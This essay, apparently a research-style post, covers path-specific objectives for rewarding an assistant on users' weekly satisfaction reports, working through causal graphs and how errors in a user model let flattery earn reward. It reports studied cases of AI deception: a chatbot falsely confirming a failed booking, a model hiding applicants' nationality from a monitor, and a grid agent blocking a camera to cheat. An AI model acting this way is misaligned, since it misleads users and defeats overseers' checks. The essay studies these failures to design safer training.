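# Modelling how a user arrives at a satisfaction report, for rewards that credit only approved causal paths

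## From what happens to a user to what the user reports

A path-specific objective is a training objective that rewards an AI system only for influence that reaches the measured reward through approved causal routes. Other influence gets no credit, even if it raises the measured reward just as much. Researchers have proposed such objectives for cases where something between the system and its reward is easy to abuse. The clearest example is a user, whose own report of how satisfied or well they are serves as the reward.

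Suppose a developer asks a user every Sunday evening, "How satisfied are you with your week?" and uses the answer, a number from 0 to 10, as the reward for training an assistant. The assistant can raise that number by helping the week go well, for example by chasing an insurance claim, finding a plumber, or moving a meeting so that the user can get to a daughter's concert. It can also raise the number without changing the week, by dwelling on the two good days and remarking that most people would envy them, which persuades the user that the week went well. Or it can cheer the user up with a few jokes and an old holiday photo a minute before the question appears. Presumably the developer wanted to reward the assistant for improving the week itself.

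Rewards of roughly this kind are already being considered. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, describe a growing interest in training language models directly on user feedback such as thumbs-up clicks. The data costs the company nothing, and satisfied users are good for business. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for human wellbeing, recommends that providers offer at least one opt-in mode aimed at the long term. That mode's reward would combine approval in the moment with signals such as reduced regret and steady progress toward the user's goals.

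### Five variables and seven arrows

Causal models give us terms for telling the routes apart. A variable is anything that can take different values. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second, so changing the first can change the second even when every other variable in the model is held fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, with arrows from the gas knob to the gas level, from the gas level and the igniter to the flame, and from the flame to the meat. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the gas level were left out, the model would correctly have an arrow straight from the knob to the flame.

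For the Sunday question five variables will do:

- **Action**: what the assistant does during the week and just before the question.
- **Experience**: what actually happens to the user.
- **Beliefs**: what the user thinks happened, and how well they think it went.
- **Mood**: how the user feels at the moment of answering.
- **Report**: the number.

The assistant's action has arrows to experience, beliefs and mood. Experience has arrows to mood and to beliefs, because people mostly notice what happens to them. Beliefs and mood each have an arrow to the report. Experience has no arrow to the report, so something that happened on Tuesday can affect Sunday's answer only through its lasting effects on the user's beliefs and mood.

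A path, in what follows, is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, and a variable in the middle of such a chain is a mediator. Four paths lead from the action to the report:

- The *help path* runs action → experience → beliefs → report. The plumber comes, the user knows that the kitchen is dry, and the answer goes up.
- The *persuasion path* runs action → beliefs → report. The kitchen is as wet as before.
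- The *cheering path* runs action → mood → report.
- The *afterglow path* runs action → experience → mood → report. The week went well, so the user is in good spirits on Sunday.

On the afterglow path, the assistant really helped the user, but part of the rise in reported satisfaction came through a passing mood. Whether that part should be rewarded depends on whether mood counts as wellbeing, which someone has to decide.

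The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a missing arrow in a graph as a claim that a causal relation is absent, just as an arrow is a claim that one is present. The graph above has no arrow from mood to beliefs, which implies that a cheerful user and an irritable one remember the same week in the same way. That is doubtful. Adding the arrow would increase the number of paths from four to six, since cheering and afterglow could then also affect the report by changing what the user remembers. The graph also doesn't give the size of any effect. It shows that mood affects the report, but an equation is needed to specify whether a good joke raises the report by a tenth of a point or two points. Here, a user model is the graph together with those equations.

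An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes and leaving the rest of the system alone. In the graph, this removes the arrows that point into the variable. Randomised trials try to do the same thing in practice. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide which users watch a comedy clip before the Sunday question, the coin influences who is cheerful but has no connection with how anybody's week went. Any average difference between the two groups' answers, beyond chance, must come from the clip.

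### Paying for the help path

In the ordinary arrangement, the reward is the user's report. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test for which variables a system then has reason to influence. They call such a reason an instrumental control incentive, and prove that a causal graph allows one on a variable exactly when a path runs from the system's decision through that variable to the reward. Their example is a recommender that chooses posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions, so the recommender may gain by shifting those opinions. For instance, it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on.

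On the Sunday graph, the same test picks out experience, beliefs and mood. It can't rank them, because it uses only the arrows and not the strength of each effect. The graph therefore shows that nothing in the reward discourages persuasion, but not that the assistant will prefer persuading the user to getting the plumbing fixed. The assistant will probably favour whichever method takes less effort, and telling jokes takes much less effort than arranging a plumber.

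In a simulation by Williams and colleagues, training did favour the easier method of changing what the user believes. A user asks a chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. If the chatbot mentions the error, the user tends to give a poor rating. The chatbot, a small language model that had already been safety-trained, learned to say that the booking had succeeded. This is the persuasion path, since the user's belief changes but their experience does not (they still have no ticket). The users were also language models, so the experiment doesn't show how real travellers rate chatbots. But the result doesn't depend on unusually gullible users, since nobody in their position could have seen the failed booking. Asking users for a rating weekly would give some lies time to come out before they answered.

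A path-based reward handles these cases differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user would answer 5 if the assistant only asked the question, which we take as the baseline action, and that the plumber, the persuasion and the jokes would each raise the answer to 7. A developer who rewards the report gives the assistant 7 in every case. If the reward covers only the help path, the assistant gets 2 for the plumber, which is the gain over the baseline, and 0 for the persuasion or the jokes. If the plumber and the jokes each add one point, the answer is still 7, but the assistant gets 1. Formally, the developer uses the user model to calculate what the report would have been if the action had changed the user's experience as it did but its effects along the other arrows had stayed at the baseline.

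Holding beliefs and mood fixed would close the help path as well as the persuasion path, because beliefs sit on both. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) instead switches off paths and leaves the variables free to move. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if a new version caused no headaches. Setting everyone's headache to zero answers a different question, since people also get headaches for other reasons and will go on taking aspirin for them. The manufacturer needs to cut the link from drug to headache and leave all other headaches in place. Similarly, the developer wants to cut the link from the assistant to the user's mood and leave in place the effects of everything else, such as the weather or family.

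Questions like this often arise about people. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) separates the effect a job-search programme had through participants finding work from any effect that first passed through a change in their self-efficacy (confidence in their own abilities). In AI safety, Taylor (2016) described an early version of the idea in *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, crediting it to Chris Olah. Her system picks the action that scores best while ignoring whatever the action does through one named channel. If that channel is the program that computes its reward, the system has no reason to rewrite the program. Taylor added that specifying the channel precisely would be difficult in any practical application, and it seems even harder when the channel is somebody's beliefs.

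Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned the idea into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world *delicate* when it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. One example is a person's political beliefs. They train the system only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. The Sunday case is a little harder, because the user's beliefs about the week are delicate and the approved path runs through them.

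### A better question, or a penalty for changing people

Rewording the question might weaken the arrow from mood to report, but it does nothing about persuasion. Suppose the developer asks, "Leaving aside how you feel right now, how satisfied are you with your week?" A user who has been persuaded that the week went better than it did will sincerely give an answer that is too high. The same problem applies to the regret that *Position* proposes reducing, at least if the developer measures regret by asking. Progress toward a goal is safer when someone can count it from outside, in pages written or kilometres run, but then the reward no longer measures how satisfied the user is.

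Any rewritten reward is also limited here, because to reward beliefs and moods directly, the developer would have to say which ones a user ought to have. Farquhar and colleagues consider this an unenviable task, and they think that for some beliefs even writing down a ranking may be unethical. With a path-specific objective, the developer doesn't have to decide what the user should believe about the week, only that the assistant should gain nothing by changing that belief directly.

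Another option is to penalise the assistant for changing the user at all. This would penalise getting a plumber as well as telling jokes, since a user whose kitchen is dry believes something new and probably feels better. It would also give the assistant a reason to undo changes that follow from its help. Suppose the assistant frees up a Thursday evening and the user spends it at a choir, makes friends, and changes a little. Under the penalty, the assistant has a reason to reverse that change. Under a path-specific objective that approves only the help path, the user's better mood after choir does not affect the assistant's reward. Farquhar and colleagues make the same distinction between a system that does not intend to affect a delicate state and one that tries to keep the state constant. However, the path-specific objective does not stop the assistant from depressing or flattering the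 user by accident.

### Every path ends in the same number

An answer of 7 looks the same whether it came from the plumber or from the jokes. The developer can't tell from the reports alone which path produced them, and so needs another source of information.

A developer could deduct points for jokes and flattery in the transcript without modelling the user's psychology, and this may be good enough for crude cases. It works less well when a single message affects the report through several paths at once. "You finished your tax return on Wednesday" reminds the user of something true, may lift their mood, and may even improve the week itself if it saves them an hour of looking for a form they have already posted. The mix depends on the reader. A forgetful user gets mostly the reminder, while an anxious one gets mostly the relief. The five-variable graph is also too coarse for a designer who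 wants to reward reminders, because its arrow from action to beliefs carries both truthful reminders and flattering inventions.

By randomising what the assistant does, a developer can measure an action's total effect on the average report. Dividing that effect among causal paths is harder, as Pearl's aspirin example shows. To isolate the drug's own effect, one would have to give each patient the drug along with the amount of aspirin that patient would have taken without it. But nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Likewise, if the assistant told jokes this week, nobody can observe how the user would have reported on the same week in the mood they would have been in without the jokes. The developer has to fill this gap with assumptions about how people arrive at their answers, and these assumptions are the user model.

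Everitt and colleagues needed the same thing for their recommender. They reward it for the clicks that a separate model of the user's preferences predicts, so it gains nothing by shifting the real user's opinions. They note that the model must predict what the user would originally have clicked. A model that had absorbed the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions would restore the incentive to shift them.

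Some causal approaches to reward do not model how a user arrives at a report. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) also draws a causal graph, but its variables are the prompt and response, the true reward, the human's preference label, and spurious features such as the length of the response. An arrow from length to label represents the rater's bias toward long answers, and the method tries to build a reward model whose score does not change with length. Length can be measured directly from the response, but a user's mood cannot be measured directly, and asking about it produces another report.

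Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge practical obstacles. Drawing the graph is difficult when it is unclear how to divide the world into variables, psychological states such as beliefs are hard to observe, and deciding which states are delicate is an ethical choice. Anyone who wants to use this design for the Sunday question therefore has to settle who builds the model of the user and who decides which of its paths are approved. They also need to know what evidence there is that the model's arrows match the actual causes inside a person, and how mistakes in the model would affect training. If it credits the plumber with a point that came from the jokes, the assistant is rewarded for the jokes, and training will reinforce them.

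## How a path-specific objective uses a model of the user

### Robust state and delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues start with a reinforcement learning system, which takes an action in each state and collects reward as it moves between states. They split every state into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S, which holds everything the designers are happy for the system to influence in pursuit of reward. In their recommender example, they put users' tastes in Z and users' loyalty to the service in S, assuming it is acceptable to earn loyalty by recommending well.

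Leaving Z out of the reward function doesn't protect it. S and Z affect each other from one step to the next, so a system can change Z now to collect more reward through S later.

The difficulty of ranking people's beliefs is one reason a part of the world can be hard to write a reward for. The reward may also be illegal, as with a trading system that sets out to move a market price. Or designers may want to keep roles separate, much as a judge applies the law without regard to the political consequences.

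Farquhar and colleagues add that some rewards are unenforceable, which matters when the reward is a user's report. If Z contains the process that produces the reward, a system that alters the process may also remove the penalty for altering it. On Sunday evening the user's beliefs are part of that process. A developer could ask users to give the assistant a lower rating for misleading them, but users who don't realise they were misled won't do so.

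### Testing for a control incentive

Everitt and colleagues define a control incentive by means of a swap. Let a be the action that earns the most expected reward, and let X be the variable in question. Now suppose that X had responded as if the system had taken some other action d, while everything else went on responding to a. The system has a control incentive on X if, for some d, the swap changes the expected reward:

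E[U(a, X(d))] ≠ E[U(a, X(a))]

Here U is the total reward, X(d) is the value X takes after action d, and E is an average over the randomness in the model. If several actions tie for best, the condition must hold for each.

Suppose the assistant's best action is to tell jokes, and the jokes raise the user's answer from 5 to 7. In the swap, the assistant still tells the jokes, but the user's mood is what it would have been without them. The answer falls back to 5, so the assistant has a control incentive on mood. It has no control incentive on the weather, which its actions don't affect, or on whether the user repeats the jokes at work on Monday, which happens after the report and can't change it.

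The last two cases contain half of the proof that the graphical test works. If no chain of arrows leads from the action to X, the swap leaves X unchanged. If no chain leads from X to the reward, the swap changes X but not the reward. For the other half, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, take any graph with a path from the action through X to the reward and build a toy model on it. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all the others stay at 0. The best action is then 1, which gives a reward of 1, and swapping in the value X would have had under action 0 lowers the reward to 0. Such a path therefore makes a control incentive possible, but it doesn't guarantee one, because a particular user may be unaffected by jokes.

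According to *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), the agent needs both the ability and a motive to influence the variable. Carey and colleagues think designers can do little about a recommender's ability to influence opinions, so they change what it is rewarded for, as a path-specific objective does.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intentions from control incentives. An intention concerns why an agent chose its policy (its rule for picking actions), while a control incentive concerns whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. The paper also proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through the outcome to its reward. If the graph that the agent optimises has no such path, the agent has neither an intention to cause the outcome nor an incentive to control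 it.

### Pricing an action against a default

To calculate the reward, Farquhar and colleagues pick a default action, a₀, and work out the value that the delicate state would have taken if the system had done that instead. They write this value into the model and score the real action against it:

path-specific reward for a = U(a, Z(a₀))

An ordinary learner receives the reward U(a, Z(a)). Strictly speaking, the path-specific effect is the gain over the default action a₀, U(a, Z(a₀)) − U(a₀, Z(a₀)). The second term doesn't depend on the system's action, so subtracting it never changes which action is best.

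In the graph, this means deleting the arrows from the system's actions to Z and the arrows from S to Z at every later step. If the designers deleted only the first set, the system could still influence Z through S. The arrows out of Z stay, so the delicate state still affects the rest of the world and the reward, and the system has to deal with people as they are.

The designer has to calculate both terms inside a model, because nobody can observe the same week twice. If the system acts many times, the designer also has to assume a policy for its later actions, so that the effect of today's action has a definite size.

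The remaining problem is to estimate Z(a₀), and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do so. The right-hand column below shows each one applied to the user's mood on Sunday.

| Baseline | How the designer gets the value | What it needs | Mood on Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | Simulate the delicate state under a policy that the designer trusts | A good simulation of the whole system | The mood if the assistant had only ever asked the question |
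| Rule for the state | Apply a rule for how the delicate state changes from step to step | Knowledge of how it tends to change by itself | A drift back toward the user's usual Sunday mood |
| Frozen state | Keep the delicate state at its present value | A record of that value, and little natural change | The mood just before the assistant spoke |

They regard the default policy as the most principled choice and the other two as rules of thumb. Everitt and colleagues use the frozen state when they reward a recommender through a separate model of the user's original tastes. Freezing works badly for beliefs about a week, since the user hasn't formed any on Monday morning. The default policy is also awkward, because a user who has had a chatty assistant for a year would be puzzled, and perhaps hurt, if it suddenly did nothing but ask for a satisfaction rating.

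Whichever method the designer picks, the estimate must not depend on anything the action affects. A mood reading taken after the first joke would restore the control incentive. If the designer fills in Z's actual value, the formula reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The agent can take a long route or a short one along a river, where a person is standing. The person's position is the delicate state. The long route earns 1, because most of the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short route earns 10 if it is clear, and nothing happens if the person is there. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself.

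The ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and collects a reward of 10. For the path-specific agent, the designers hold the person's position fixed, scoring every plan as if the person were still on the path. Barging and then taking the short way now scores 0 and the long way scores 1, so the agent goes the long way and collects 1. Farquhar and colleagues don't regard the lower reward as a failure, because the reward function counts ice cream and ignores the effect on the person. They rescore both agents with a penalty of 11 for barging, which was not part of either agent's training. The ordinary agent's score drops to −1, while the path-specific agent's stays at 1.

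In a second version, the path-specific agent takes a random action one time in ten and occasionally knocks the person into the river by accident. The frozen position is then "in the river", and the agent takes the short way. Its average rises to 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty. Farquhar and colleagues count this as an advantage, since an agent that never took the short way would do worse on the corrected score. But the objective gives the agent no reason to rescue the person or to avoid pushing them in.

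The designers point out that in a world this small they could just have penalised barging. The example represents cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

### Reports have no long way round

The ice-cream agent can earn some reward through paths that avoid the delicate state, but an assistant whose reward is the user's report can't. In the five-variable graph, only the user's beliefs and mood have arrows to the report, so the assistant's actions can affect its reward only through them.

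If a developer puts beliefs and mood in Z and experience in S, following the construction exactly removes the arrows to beliefs and mood from both the action and experience. Nothing the assistant does can then change its reward. With the invented figures used earlier, the plumber, the persuasion, the jokes and doing nothing all score 5. The assistant therefore has no incentive to manipulate the user or to help them. Recommenders avoid this problem because the choice of posts affects clicks directly as well as through the user's opinions.

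Reclassifying beliefs as robust restores the reward for the plumber, but also the reward for persuasion. The plumber and persuasion both affect the report through the user's beliefs, so classifying whole variables as delicate or robust cannot reward one without the other.

### Arrow by arrow

The general definition in Farquhar and colleagues' paper is broader than the construction they use. It lets the developer choose any set of arrows. The chosen arrows carry the influence of the real action, and the others carry the influence of the default. For the help path, the developer chooses the arrows from action to experience, from experience to beliefs and from beliefs to the report. The arrows from action to beliefs, from action to mood and from experience to mood carry the influence of the default.

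Some notation shows how much this changes. Write e(a) for the user's experience when the assistant does a. Write b(e, a) for the beliefs the user forms when their experience is e and the assistant does a, m(e, a) for their mood in the same circumstances, and r(b, m) for the report. There are then three quantities to compare:

- The report the user actually gives: r( b(e(a), a), m(e(a), a) )
- The construction with beliefs and mood both delicate: r( b(e(a₀), a₀), m(e(a₀), a₀) )
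- The help path alone: r( b(e(a), a₀), m(e(a₀), a₀) )

The second line doesn't contain the action a, so every action scored 5. In the third line, a appears once, inside the experience that the user's beliefs respond to. The plumber scores 7 again, while persuasion and jokes stay at 5. A developer who also wants to reward the afterglow would change the mood term to m(e(a), a₀).

Keeping that one arrow leaves the chain from action through experience and beliefs to the report intact, so by the graphical test the assistant has a control incentive on the user's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their construction leaves no control incentive on any delicate variable, but that guarantee does not hold when this arrow is kept. The developer gets a narrower guarantee that the assistant gains from changing the user's beliefs only if it does so by changing what happens to the user.

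That still allows behaviour the developer may not like. An assistant gets no reward for correcting a mistake in the user's pension if the user never notices, but it gets a large reward for leaving flowers on the doorstep. It might also ask three friends to call and say how well the user seems to be doing, and those calls would really take place.

### What the extra detail demands of the user model

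All four obstacles that Farquhar and colleagues list for their method get worse when the developer works with single arrows.

To draw the causal graph, the developer has to decide where the user's mind ends and the rest of the world begins, as in the original construction. The developer must now also separate the assistant's actions from the user's experience, even though a conversation with the assistant is itself an experience. If flattery counts as an experience, its effect on satisfaction falls on the approved path and the assistant gets credit for it. But if conversation never counts, the assistant gets no credit for keeping a lonely user company.

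The graph becomes harder to handle when it covers several days. Much of what an assistant does is tell people things. Suppose it mentions on Tuesday that a local choir needs altos, and on Thursday the user goes along and enjoys it. The influence runs from the action to Tuesday's beliefs, then to Thursday's experience, then to Sunday's beliefs and the report. If the developer cuts every arrow from the action to beliefs, the assistant gets no credit for good advice. If the developer keeps the arrow to Tuesday's beliefs, the advice earns credit, but so does telling the user on Tuesday that their week is going better than most people's, provided they still believe it on Sunday. The developer wants to credit influence that runs from Tuesday's beliefs to Thursday's experience, but not influence that runs from Tuesday's beliefs directly to Sunday's. That makes Tuesday's beliefs a recanting witness,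 a variable that leads into both an approved path and a blocked one.

Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify the path-specific effects in their setting, except those within a single time step. The rest can be identified under stronger assumptions. A designer can build these assumptions into a simulated environment, where the equations are known, but someone has to justify them for a real user.

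Even in the single-step case, the effects of help and talk can interact. Suppose the plumber alone raises the user's answer from 5 to 7, and talking up the week alone raises it from 5 to 6. Together they raise it to 9, because the talk works better when the assistant can point to a dry kitchen. The help-path formula credits the assistant with 2 for doing both, since it evaluates the plumber as if the assistant had said nothing. Subtracting the talk's separate gain of 1 from the total gain of 4 would instead give 3. A randomised trial can measure the plumber's effect without the talk, at least on average, by having some assistants send the plumber and say nothing. The choir case allows no such trial, because the assistant helped by talking.

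A more basic difference between the two designs is what happens when the user model is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues point out that all their approximations remove the control incentive, even where the estimates are inaccurate. This is because the value they substitute for Z doesn't depend on the action. If the designer guesses the user's default mood wrongly, the assistant may choose badly between two kinds of help, but it still gets no reward for changing the mood. The arrow-by-arrow design doesn't protect beliefs in this way, because their value has to change with the action, through experience, and the user model has to estimate by how much. If the model attributes some of the effect of talk to experience, the assistant is rewarded for talk.

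The arrow-by-arrow design also makes observation harder. It needs readings of the user's beliefs and a record of the user's experience that doesn't come from the user's own account, because that account already contains the beliefs. The plumber's invoice can serve as this record for the kitchen, but it is harder to think of a comparable record for an evening with a daughter.

The last obstacle is moral. Working with causal arrows requires more decisions about what counts as delicate, because the afterglow and the truthful reminder must each be judged separately. Different decisions give different formulas, and the user's reports can't show which formula is right.

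### When nobody is trying

Removing a system's incentive to influence a delicate state makes the system safe only if influence not aimed at that state is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues call this property *stability*. They compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right spots but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. They also borrow the distinction between safety and security from computing. Making users type a repository's name before deleting it prevents accidents but doesn't stop an intruder. Their method suits states that, like the repository, are safe against accidents but not secure against attack.

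Farquhar and colleagues describe two kinds of system for which stability might be a reasonable assumption. Designers can isolate the first kind, such as the program that computes a reward, and the second already withstands competing pressures. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people hear arguments from many directions and most can think for themselves. These are hypotheses, and they say that stability is a matter of degree and has to be established case by case, although an example can prove a state unstable. In their recommender simulation, users' tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random.

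A user's beliefs about their own week seem moderately stable by this standard, because evidence such as a wet floor, a bank statement or a frank sister's account can correct a wrong impression. The user's mood in the minute before they are asked how satisfied they are is much less stable. Almost anything can shift it, and a personal assistant may be the only one talking to the user at that moment.

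Armstrong and Gorman pointed out that a delicate state statistically linked to the reward may shift systematically even though the system has no incentive to shift it. Farquhar and colleagues take up this problem and imagine a user who would be radicalised by the content they find most interesting. A recommender that pursues only interest will radicalise this user as reliably as one that aimed to. The control-incentive test can't detect this problem, since Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude side effects from their definition, even those that every optimal policy has.

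Something similar could happen with the Sunday question. Suppose the assistant gets credit only through the help path, and the best way to improve people's weeks is to do everything for them. After a year, the user may believe that they can't book a train without it, even though the assistant got no credit for creating that belief. Farquhar and colleagues call such cases incentivised side effects and leave them to future work, so their paper doesn't help a developer who has to decide now.

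Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable serves as a proxy for it, because an incentive on the proxy can lead to the same decisions. For example, a developer might record the plumber's visit whenever the user types "thanks, all fixed". A cheerful or misinformed user types this more readily, so the assistant would have reason to influence the user's mood and beliefs, even though the graph labels the entry as experience.

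### Approval given at each step

An assistant that talks to somebody every day could also spend Monday and Tuesday predicting a dreadful week, so that an ordinary one looks good by Sunday. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this kind of multi-step scheme without modelling the user. Its method is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the rewards that follow, whereas MONA credits it only for its own step. To keep the system from becoming short-sighted, an overseer adds an approval score, which estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

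Farquhar, Varma and colleagues apply the same graphical test to this arrangement and show that a MONA agent has a control incentive on the current state, reward and approval, but not on later states and rewards. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on later states and rewards too. In the example above, the gloomy forecasts on Monday would have to win approval that day.

In one of their experiments, a language model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it correctly 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its phrasing, for example by summarising identical finances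 more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it did not learn to do this, and its decisions stayed the same when the researchers switched the nationality.

In a second setting, an agent on a small grid has to push one box into a hole, and it can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the data released with the original work and found cheating in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and in none with MONA. Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one. The best version also produced no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. Heath trained for at most about 3,000 steps, while the original work used about a million. An agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat yet, so these results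 are weak evidence about whether learned overseers are safe.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues state that the agent can still gain by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well, which is a problem for user reports. They also say that MONA can't solve sycophancy, where a chatbot tells people what they want to hear, because flattery can work in a single answer. David Lindner, a co-author, concedes this in an interview with Filan (2025), but argues that misbehaviour within one step is easier to catch because a system has fewer ways to deceive an overseer in one step than in ten.

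That argument is reasonable when the overseer is a trained reviewer with enough time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues suggest that the overseer could also draw on prediction markets or research teams. The argument is much weaker when the overseer is the user. The chatbot that falsely confirmed a ticket booking needed only one step to mislead the user, who had no way to catch it.

Filan also raises with Lindner an objection that he credits to Richard Ngo. An overseer approves an action by imagining where it will lead, and a system can game the imagined future as well as the real one. For example, a user may approve of the message "I've found a specialist who handles claims like yours" because they expect a payout that never comes.

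A user's approval also has to come at the right time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues insist that it should not depend on what happened after the action. When they based approval in the loan task on the decision that a frozen copy of the model later made, the agent again learned to cheat, conveying nationality through the tone of its summary. The Sunday question fails this condition because it is about what happened. It would also work badly as the only reward for a myopic assistant, because it would train only the final step, the remark made before the question. By then the plumber has gone home, and the assistant can only cheer the user up or persuade them.

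Under MONA, the assistant would earn credit for the plumber only if the user approved the booking when the assistant proposed it on Tuesday. That rating can't reflect how the job went, and it depends heavily on how the assistant phrases the proposal. A developer could run the path-specific calculation on that rating instead, and reward the assistant according to the approval the user would have given if it had described the same plan in neutral words. This would require a smaller user model, because the model wouldn't have to predict what the user remembers five days later. It would still have to separate the user's response to the plan from their response to persuasive wording.

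## How errors in the user model let manipulation earn reward

An example with invented numbers shows how a wrong user model can let manipulation earn reward. Each week the assistant divides one unit of effort between help, h, and flattery, f, so h + f = 1. Every quantity is measured as a change from a week in which the assistant does nothing.

- Experience: E = h
- Beliefs: B = E + 1.5f
- Mood: M = 2f
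- Report: R = 0.6B + 0.4M

Help improves the user's week, and the user notices. Flattery doesn't change the week, but it raises the user's opinion of it more than help does, and it also raises their mood. For now, the example leaves out the arrow from experience to mood, so there is no afterglow path.

Combining the equations gives R = 0.6h + 1.7f. Of the 1.7 that a unit of flattery adds to the report, 0.9 comes through beliefs and 0.8 through mood. An assistant trained on the report puts all its effort into flattery and raises the report by 1.7, while the user's experience doesn't improve. The correct path-specific objective sets f to 0 in the equations for beliefs and mood, which leaves a reward of 0.6h. An assistant trained on that reward puts all its effort into help, and the report rises by 0.6. Someone who looked only at average reports would think the helpful assistant was worse.

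The rest depends on whether the developer's equations are right. A *leak* is reward that reaches the assistant through influence the developer meant to exclude.

### A missing arrow from action to beliefs

Suppose the developer assumes that users simply believe what happens to them, and draws the graph without an arrow from action to beliefs. The graph then contains no persuasion to block. The developer measures B exactly with a questionnaire and uses 0.6 times the reading as the reward. The assistant now earns 0.6h + 0.9f, so flattery earns more than help, 0.9 to 0.6. A better questionnaire wouldn't fix this, because the error is in the graph and not in the measurement.

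The leak disappears if the developer calculates beliefs from the faulty graph instead of measuring them. The graph has no arrow from action to beliefs, so the developer's equation is B = E and the reward is 0.6h. The graph is still wrong, but flattery earns nothing because it can affect the reward only through a measured value. Farquhar and colleagues note that the designer can calculate the objective in simulation even if the agent can't see part of the state, as long as the designer knows that part. Nobody knows a user's beliefs in this sense, so a developer will be tempted to measure them.

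Staying inside the simulator can also distort the reward. Suppose the developer fits the equation for beliefs to logs from an earlier assistant, which added 0.4 units of flattery to every unit of help. In those logs beliefs rise by 1.6 for each unit of help, so the fitted equation is B = 1.6E and the reward is 0.96h. This rewards help too much, though it doesn't reward flattery. With several kinds of help, the error would distort the choice among them. If the earlier assistant praised people lavishly when it reminded them of birthdays but not of tax deadlines, birthday reminders would look more valuable than they are.

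Misjudging the value of a blocked variable also seems fairly harmless, at least in one test. Farquhar and colleagues ran their recommender simulation with each of their three baselines. The baselines can't all be right about users' tastes, yet each slowed the drift in those tastes by a similar amount, with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

### Mood counted as experience

A developer can also get every arrow right but define "experience" too broadly. Suppose they decide that how the user feels is part of what happens to the user, and merge mood into experience. The effect of flattery on mood then lies on an approved path. The reward becomes 0.6h + 0.8f, so flattery earns the higher reward, 0.8 to 0.6.

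Moving the calculation into a simulator doesn't fix this. The simulator has the correct equation, M = 2f, and the developer has set it to credit the result.

Even a developer who counts a good mood as part of a good week would probably want to distinguish the user's mood during the week from their mood just before the question, and the merged variable can't separate the two.

### A measure that misses part of the mood

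Suppose the developer blocks persuasion correctly and tries to remove the effect of mood by measuring mood and subtracting 0.4 times the reading from the report. If the measure captures only a share s of the rise in mood that flattery causes, the reward becomes 0.6h + 0.8(1 − s)f.

Flattery earns more reward only if 0.8(1 − s) is more than 0.6, that is, if s is below 0.25. A fairly poor measure of mood is therefore good enough, as long as a unit of effort produces only one unit of flattery. If it produces two, the reward that leaks through doubles, and flattery earns more whenever s is below 0.625. In general, if a unit of effort produces k units of flattery, the measure has to capture at least 1 − 0.75/k of the mood.

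| Units of flattery per unit of effort | Share of mood the measure must capture |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 10 | 92.5% |

A language model can write flattery with almost no effort, so the lower rows seem more realistic to me than the top one. But helping also takes less effort as assistants learn to book and file things.

If s were a known constant, the developer could remove the leak by dividing the reading by s, but s may depend on the kind of flattery. Suppose the measure captures 90% of the lift from jokes and 10% from quiet praise. On test data with equal amounts of both, s averages 0.5, and the developer concludes that help will earn more reward than flattery. But praise alone leaks 0.72, more than the 0.6 for help. Training would shift the assistant's effort to praise, and the average from the test data would no longer apply.

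Small leaks can also combine to let flattery win. Suppose cheerful users remember the week more fondly, so that mood adds 0.3M to beliefs, and the developer's graph lacks that arrow. If the developer uses measured beliefs and removes only the direct effect of flattery on them, the missing arrow leaks another 0.6 × 0.3 × 2f = 0.36f. Neither this nor the 0.4f that leaks when the mood measure captures half of the mood is enough for flattery to win, but their total of 0.76f is.

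The assistant switches suddenly from all help to all flattery because the equations are linear. If help and flattery both had diminishing returns, with effects that grew as the square root of effort, the assistant would split its effort between them. About 31% of the effort would go to flattery if the measure captured half of the mood, and just under 2% if it captured 90%. Any uncaptured mood would lead to some flattery, so there would be no safe threshold, but a small uncaptured share would do little damage.

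### Controlling for mood can give the wrong weights

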